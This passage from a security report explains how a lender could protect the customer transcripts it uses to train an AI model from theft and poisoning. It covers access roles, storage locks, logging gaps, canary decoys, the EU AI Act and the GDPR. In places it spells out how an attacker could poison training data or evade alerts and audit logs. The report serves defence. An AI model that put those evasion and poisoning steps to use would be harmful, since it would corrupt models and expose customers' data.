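| SLSA | How a piece of software was built, with its builder, settings and dependencies |
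| in-toto | Verifiable claims about individual steps in a supply chain |
| Sigstore | Signatures on such claims, with a public log |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM and SPDX AI profiles | Lists of models, datasets, software and settings, with their provenance |

The same paper warns against treating any of these records as proof that a system is safe. Entries in a bill of materials can also differ in quality. One tool the paper describes marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, because a supplier's claim that it used a certain dataset is weaker evidence than a hash taken while the training job ran.

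There is little evidence that AI developers use these standards for training data. *AIBoMGen* presents its system as a reference design, not a production-ready service. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an audit in which the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project, found missing or ambiguous licence and authorship information across widely used datasets. If publishers often leave out who wrote the data, few are likely to record every processing step.

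Some publishers of large image datasets now provide hashes, but that doesn't show whether users check them, and an unchecked hash offers no protection. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many companies sign their training data or stop a training run when a check fails.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will make some of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 10* requires their providers to have proper practices for managing training data. These must cover how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also cover preparation work such as annotation and labelling, according to activeMind.legal's online copy of *Article 10*. The lender would therefore have to consider its contractor's labels as well as its own transcripts.

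The official text of Article 15(5), in the European Commission's *Article 15*, calls for measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. Neither article names hashes, signatures or any other method. A provider could use signed manifests as part of its compliance, but they would not be enough, because they do nothing about data that was poisoned before signing.

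The Act applies to providers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The lender's support chatbot probably isn't high-risk if it only answers questions, but a model trained on the same transcripts to score loan applicants would be.

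Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the supporting technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates now in force are:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

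Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A private lender that launched a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design could therefore keep using it without ever complying with Article 10 or 15.

The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If the lender builds its credit-scoring model on someone else's base model, the agreement may be its best chance of learning anything about the pretraining data.

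## Which access controls limit both tampering and theft?

Narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and network restrictions limit both tampering and theft, because they restrict what anyone can do with a stolen credential. Separately held encryption keys help mainly against theft, while write-protected storage helps mainly against tampering. No setting on the lender's buckets can stop a supplier from losing data it was allowed to copy, or keep out a false transcript that a customer created by chatting.

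### One job for each identity

The lender could keep raw transcripts, cleaned transcripts and approved snapshots in separate buckets, and give each identity only the permissions it needs for its step.

| Identity | What it may do | What a thief could copy | What a thief could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector (the chat software) | Add files to the raw bucket | Nothing already stored | Add false transcripts, but not alter real ones |
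| Cleaning program | Read raw files, add cleaned ones | The raw transcripts | Add false transcripts to the cleaned set |
| Reviewer (a person) | Read cleaned files, add approved snapshots | The cleaned transcripts | Submit a false snapshot |
| Training job | Read approved snapshots | The approved snapshots | Nothing in these buckets |
| Administrator (a person) | Change permissions and settings | Nothing, until they grant themselves access | Nothing, until they grant themselves access |

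If the training job accepts only signed manifests and the reviewer's signing key is stored separately from the reviewer's login credentials, an attacker who steals the login can submit a false snapshot but can't get the job to train on it.

Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* describes ready-made roles that fit parts of this table. The Object Creator role lets the collector add files but not view, delete or overwrite them. The Object Viewer role lets the training job list and open files. The narrower Legacy Object Reader role lets an identity open files but not list them, which is enough for a job that gets the file names from a manifest. A thief with only that job's credential would have to guess the names, which helps only if they are hard to guess and the thief can't read the manifest.

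The cleaning program is the weakest point in the table because a thief with its credential could both copy the raw transcripts and add false ones to the cleaned set. The lender can reduce the number of transcripts exposed to copying by deleting each raw file soon after cleaning. If it collected its 100,000 transcripts over two years, or about 137 a day, a seven-day limit would leave roughly 960 raw transcripts for a thief to copy.

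The limits in the administrator's row are hard to enforce. Google's Storage Admin role gives full control of files as well as buckets, so the lender would need a custom role without permission to open files. Even then, anyone who can change permissions can give themselves more, so the lender could require a second person to approve permission changes.

Default settings can also defeat these controls. When someone creates a Google bucket with uniform access, meaning one set of permissions for the entire bucket, everyone with the Viewer role on the project can read its files by default. Everyone with the Editor or Owner role can also replace or delete them. If the lender's website and training data are in the same project, an engineer who was made an Editor to maintain the website could also change the training data. The lender can remove these automatic grants or keep its training data in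 a separate project that few people can access.

### Controls on the storage itself

The controls below add conditions to these permissions, such as where a request comes from or how old its credential is.

| Control | Limits reading? | Limits writing? | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking public access | Yes | Yes | Anyone with a working credential |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes | A thief who acts before they expire |
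| Network boundary | Yes | Yes | A thief on an approved machine |
| Bucket ownership check | Yes, for files sent to a stranger's bucket | Yes, for files read back from one | Misuse of the lender's own bucket |
| Separately held encryption keys | Yes | Only partly | An identity that may also use the key |
| Storage that prevents overwriting | No | Yes | New false files |

Blocking public access is the easiest control to set up. AWS has switched it on for new buckets since April 2023, although older buckets keep the settings they had. An owner can also apply it to a whole AWS account, so that an engineer who tries to make a bucket public by mistake doesn't expose anything.

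Short-lived credentials keep leaked keys from working for years. Instead of a permanent key, the training job gets a temporary one, which on AWS can last from 15 minutes to 12 hours. If a programmer pastes it into public code, it will probably have expired before a stranger finds it. But even 15 minutes can be long enough to steal the data. If each of the 100,000 transcripts is 10 kilobytes, they total about 1 gigabyte, which a thief could download in 80 seconds at 100 megabits per second. A thief who controls the machine where the job runs can also keep collecting new credentials.

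A network boundary makes the bucket accept requests only from chosen machines or networks, so a stolen key won't work from the thief's own laptop. The boundary should also restrict where the training machines can send data. Otherwise, malicious software on one of them could copy the transcripts to an outside bucket. Google lets owners filter requests to a bucket by internet address, but the Storage Admin and project Owner roles both include permission to change that filter, so a thief with either role could remove it.

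Ownership checks protect against bucket squatting. A program that uses Amazon's storage can specify which account should own the bucket, and the request fails if another account owns it. This works only if the programmer included the check.

Cloud providers normally encrypt stored files but decrypt them for any caller with permission to read. This protects the files from someone who steals a disk from a data centre, but not from someone with a stolen credential. If the lender keeps its keys in a separate service, a reader needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the file. An administrator who grants themselves access to the bucket still can't read the transcripts if someone else controls the key.

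Encryption protects much less against tampering than against theft, because an attacker can delete or replace an encrypted file without being able to read it. The training job might reject a replacement encrypted with the wrong key, but a signed manifest is a more reliable check.

### Preventing overwrites

On Amazon's storage, permission to write usually includes permission to overwrite. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes a condition that makes an upload fail if the bucket already has a file with that name. A thief could leave this condition out of their uploads, so it protects the lender only if the bucket enforces it. AWS added bucket-level enforcement in November 2024, according to *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024). The announcement presents it as protection against accidents when several programs write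 to one bucket, but the same rule would stop a thief with the collector's credential from replacing genuine transcripts.

Programs often upload large files in several parts, and the policy has to exempt the request that starts such an upload, according to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*. The rule doesn't prevent deletion, so a thief who is allowed to delete files could remove a transcript and upload a false one under the same name. The collector therefore shouldn't have permission to delete.

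A retention lock is stronger. The owner sets a period during which nobody may delete a stored file, and in the strictest mode on AWS even the root user can't shorten it. However, AWS applies this lock to each version of a file, so a thief can still upload a new version under the same name. A training job that requests the file without specifying a version will get the new one, and the model will train on the false transcript even though the genuine one is still in storage. The job therefore needs to request the exact version in the approved snapshot or check the file's hash.

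Locks also make it harder to delete personal data. If the lender locked its snapshots for five years, it could not remove a customer's transcript from them at the customer's request. A lock that ended a few weeks after the planned training run would protect the run and delay such deletions much less.

### Which logs are off by default

To find out whether someone copied or changed a file, the lender needs a log of requests for individual files. The three largest cloud providers don't keep one unless the owner asks.

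| Provider | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the owner turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Changes to buckets and their policies, for 90 days | Reading, adding or deleting files |
| Google Cloud | Changes to settings and permissions | Reading and writing data, except in some BigQuery services |
| Microsoft Azure | General measurements, such as the number of requests | Detailed logs of reads, writes and deletions |

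The AWS row comes from AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* and *Logging data events*. AWS charges extra for file-level logs and notes that they often record a high volume of activity, but owners can choose to log only certain events. If the lender packs its transcripts into 100 files, one training run makes about 100 reads, so its volume would be small. However, the log would then show which file a thief opened, but not which of the 1,000 transcripts in that file they wanted.

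According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, owners can't turn off the log of administrative changes. An administrator who secretly grants themselves access will leave a record, but the logs won't show what they read afterwards unless someone has also turned on the data logs. Owners can exempt chosen identities from the data logs. If an owner exempts the training job because it produces most of the entries, a thief with the job's credential could copy every approved transcript without appearing in those logs.

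The Azure row comes from Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*. The owner has to select each category of detailed log separately. A customer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site was receiving logs of reads and writes but not deletions, and the answer advised checking whether the setting included deletions. Logs with this gap would not show an attacker poisoning the data by deleting genuine transcripts, so the lender should delete a test file and confirm that the deletion is logged.

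The logs need protection as well. If the lender stores them in the training bucket, a thief who can delete transcripts may also be able to delete the logs that show the theft. It would be safer to store the logs in a separate account that the people and programs in the permission table can't change.

### Alerts on bulk reads

Automatic alerts work well for training data because programs access it in regular patterns. The lender's training job might read 100 files on the first Friday of each month, always from the same machines, so a read on any other day would be worth investigating. The collector never needs to read anything, so even one refused attempt to read a file suggests that someone else has its credential.

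People are less predictable. A reviewer may open 20 transcripts one day and 400 the next. If the lender sets an alert at 500 a day, a thief could take 499 a day and copy all 100,000 in about 200 days. A second alert on the monthly total would catch this sooner, but it would also go off when a reviewer had a busy month.

A fast thief may finish copying before anyone responds to an alert. The alert is still useful because the lender can cancel the credential and prevent a second theft. The lender may also be able to stop the thief from using what they found. Cursor lost control of other tools because its stolen records contained credentials, and an early warning would have given the company time to replace them.

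Alerts on writes are less effective against poisoning. The lender receives about 137 transcripts a day. An attacker who added five a day through the collector would plant 250 in 50 days and raise the daily total by less than 4%.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a decoy key or password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Its owner leaves it among real data and gets an alert if anyone tries it. The largest published test is the Dragos study of two million prompts. According to *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), the study found three breaches of AI providers. The study tested prompts sent to AI services, not files in training buckets.

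KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes how Dragos put decoys in its prompts, including working AWS keys for empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so an attempt to use it showed which prompt someone had read, when Dragos had sent it, and through which service. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them.

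The largest theft involved about 200 keys. Dragos had sent each key once, to the same provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request sent in those periods. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes from this pattern that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, but outsiders can't check that interpretation because Dragos hasn't named the providers.

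In the other two breaches, some stolen prompts had a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing them. Moore commented that a "privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The same applies to any supplier that promises not to keep the lender's transcripts, since the supplier still has to receive them.

The decoys also showed that thieves sometimes try a working key within hours, then list the account's buckets, search for other stored secrets and try to create new users so that they can return. Someone who finds a real key in the lender's transcripts could well do the same and reach the other buckets.

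Canaries can also reveal a copy that shouldn't exist. From July to October, a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name opened the decoy links in over half the prompts its models received, including about two-thirds of those marked not to be collected or retained. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the lab only the first eight characters of that link, so somebody must have had a stored copy of the whole prompt.

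This is strong evidence that canaries can detect theft and unwanted copying, because an accidental match with a long random secret is practically impossible. It doesn't show how often canaries miss them, and a thief who wants names and addresses may never try a key. Dragos sells security products, and Moore's title recommends canaries, but the evidence for each detection doesn't depend on trusting the company's general view of the risk.

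The lender could adapt the method by placing invented transcripts in its raw and cleaned buckets. If it planted 20 and a thief copied 5,000 of the 100,000 transcripts at random, the chance that the thief took at least one would be

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

or 64%. With 100 planted transcripts it would be above 99%. Some could contain a decoy key. Others could contain an invented customer with a monitored email address, which would catch thieves who use the contact details. Giving each supplier different decoys would show whose copy had leaked.

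The reviewer must remove the decoys before approving a snapshot, or the model will learn from invented conversations and might repeat a decoy key to a customer, which would set off a false theft alarm. The lender could instead leave a decoy file in the approved bucket, outside the folders that the training job reads. The file-level log would show anyone who opened it, even if they never used its contents.

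### Holding less to steal

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a purpose requires. It reduces the harm from every kind of theft, including theft from a supplier, because there is less sensitive data to steal. For example, a support model can learn how staff explain a late fee without the customer's date of birth or account number.

Deleting data sooner works in the same way, but the lender needs old snapshots to recover from poisoning. A reasonable compromise is to delete raw transcripts after a few days and keep only cleaned snapshots, with identifying details replaced, for longer.

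A program can replace each name, address or account number with an invented one of the same kind. If it uses the same replacement throughout a conversation, the model can still learn who is speaking to whom. Some organisations keep a table linking the replacements to the originals so they can find a customer's records later. The data is then only pseudonymous rather than anonymous, and the table needs at least as much protection as the original data. The lender shouldn't create such a table unless it has a use for one.

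Automatic detection misses some identifiers. In 2017, Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to find identifying words in patients' notes. It missed 2.6% of them in one collection and 0.75% in another. If each of the lender's transcripts contained ten identifying words and the program missed each one independently, about 23% of transcripts would still contain at least one identifying word at the higher rate, and about 7% at the lower rate.

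| Share of identifying words missed | Transcripts with at least one left | Out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 7% | about 7,000 |
| 2.6% | 23% | about 23,000 |

Missed identifiers would probably cluster in difficult transcripts, so fewer transcripts would be affected but each would expose more words. The network had trained on medical notes like those in the test, so it might do worse on customer chats, which have spelling mistakes, and on recorded calls, which have speech recognition errors. Newer detectors may do better, but the lender can't know its own miss rate until people check a sample by hand. Even if they find no missed identifiers in 300 random transcripts, up to about 1% of all transcripts could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

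Removing every name doesn't make a transcript anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details can identify someone. In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of people in the United States. Golle later estimated 63%, using newer census data. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye calculated in 2019 that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

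These figures measure how distinctive people are. To name someone, a thief also needs another dataset that contains both names and the same details, such as a voter list or an earlier leak. A lender's transcripts contain many details that a thief could match. For example, only one customer on a certain street may have taken out a loan of a certain amount in March.

Language models make this work cheaper. In 2023 Staab and colleagues asked models to infer details such as location and income from Reddit users' comments, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The lender can make matching harder by rounding loan amounts, replacing exact dates with months and dropping street names, but it should still treat the result as personal data.

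These steps do little to prevent poisoning. A false transcript with its names replaced teaches the model the same behaviour as before.

### What the controls would have done in real incidents

The table shows how the controls apply to incidents and security tests from earlier in the report. These judgements rest on published accounts, several of which leave out how the attacker got in.

| Incident | What would probably have helped | What would not have helped |
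|---|---|---|
| WotNot's public bucket | Blocking public access for the whole account | Short-lived credentials, since strangers needed none |
| Microsoft's sharing link | A limit on how long links last and what they cover | Blocking public access, since the account was already private |
| AWS keys in public datasets | Short-lived credentials, or a network boundary | Blocking public access |
| Unit 42's test of Google's default permissions | A service account with access to fewer buckets | Short-lived credentials, since the agent could supply new ones |
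| Uploads to a squatted Google bucket | An ownership check | Any setting on the victim's own buckets |
| The intrusion at Hugging Face | Narrower credentials on the machines that process datasets | A network boundary that trusted those machines |
| Cursor's bucket, through Fireworks | A network boundary, if the thief used outside machines | Write protection, since the thief only copied |
| Notion's chats, held by Fireworks | Sending less, or removing personal details first | Controls on Notion's own storage |
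| Uber's storage, through Fireworks | Fewer licence images, and alerts on unusual reads | A ban on public access |

The three Fireworks cases are the most worrying for a company that has already secured its own buckets. Uber and Cursor could set conditions on the storage that Fireworks used, and Cursor's read-only key prevented changes to its bucket. Notion could not set conditions on the copies stored on Fireworks' machines.

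The lender could give its contractor one batch of transcripts at a time, with names replaced, through a read-only credential that expires when the work is due. The contractor could return its labels to a separate bucket. A breach at the contractor would then expose one batch, perhaps 2,000 transcripts, instead of the full set. It would also expose any earlier batches the contractor had kept against instructions. The lender could discover that the contractor had kept them only through an audit or a well-placed canary.

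Most of these cases involved reading data, so published incidents are much stronger evidence for the controls on theft than for those on tampering. The case for write protection rests mainly on what a thief with write permission could do.

The controls also don't stop false transcripts that arrive through the customer chat. Only checking the content or the customer could keep those out of training.

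### Security and breach notices under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would apply to the lender if it is based in the EU or offers loans to people there. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the current state of technology. It mentions encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. It doesn't prescribe bucket settings, so the lender must be able to explain why its choices were adequate. Suppliers that process the data have the same duty.

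The law's definition of a personal data breach includes unauthorised alteration and loss, as well as disclosure. An attacker who rewrites real customers' transcripts to poison a model may therefore cause a breach without copying anything. Adding false transcripts about invented customers would be less likely to count, unless the attacker also saw or changed real ones.

Under Article 33, the lender must report a breach to the data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The notice has to describe the breach and, where possible, roughly how many people it affects. A lender with file-level logs might be able to report that the thief opened two files with 2,000 transcripts, while a lender without such logs may have to assume the thief took all 100,000. The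 lender can send missing details later, and it must keep its own record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

The article requires a supplier to tell the lender about a breach without undue delay, but sets no limit in hours. According to guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the lender's 72 hours normally start when the supplier informs it. A slow supplier can therefore leave customers exposed for days before the lender's deadline starts to run, which is a good reason to put a 24-hour notification limit in the contract.

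Article 34 also requires the lender to tell the affected people if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Stolen names, addresses and account details could easily meet that test, since criminals can use them for fraud. The lender is exempt if the thief can't read the stolen data, for example because it is encrypted. That exception would cover an encrypted backup taken without its key, but not transcripts copied with a credential that also let the thief decrypt them.

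In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours for notifying the authority of a breach, and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches. A company writing a response plan should check which version is in force.
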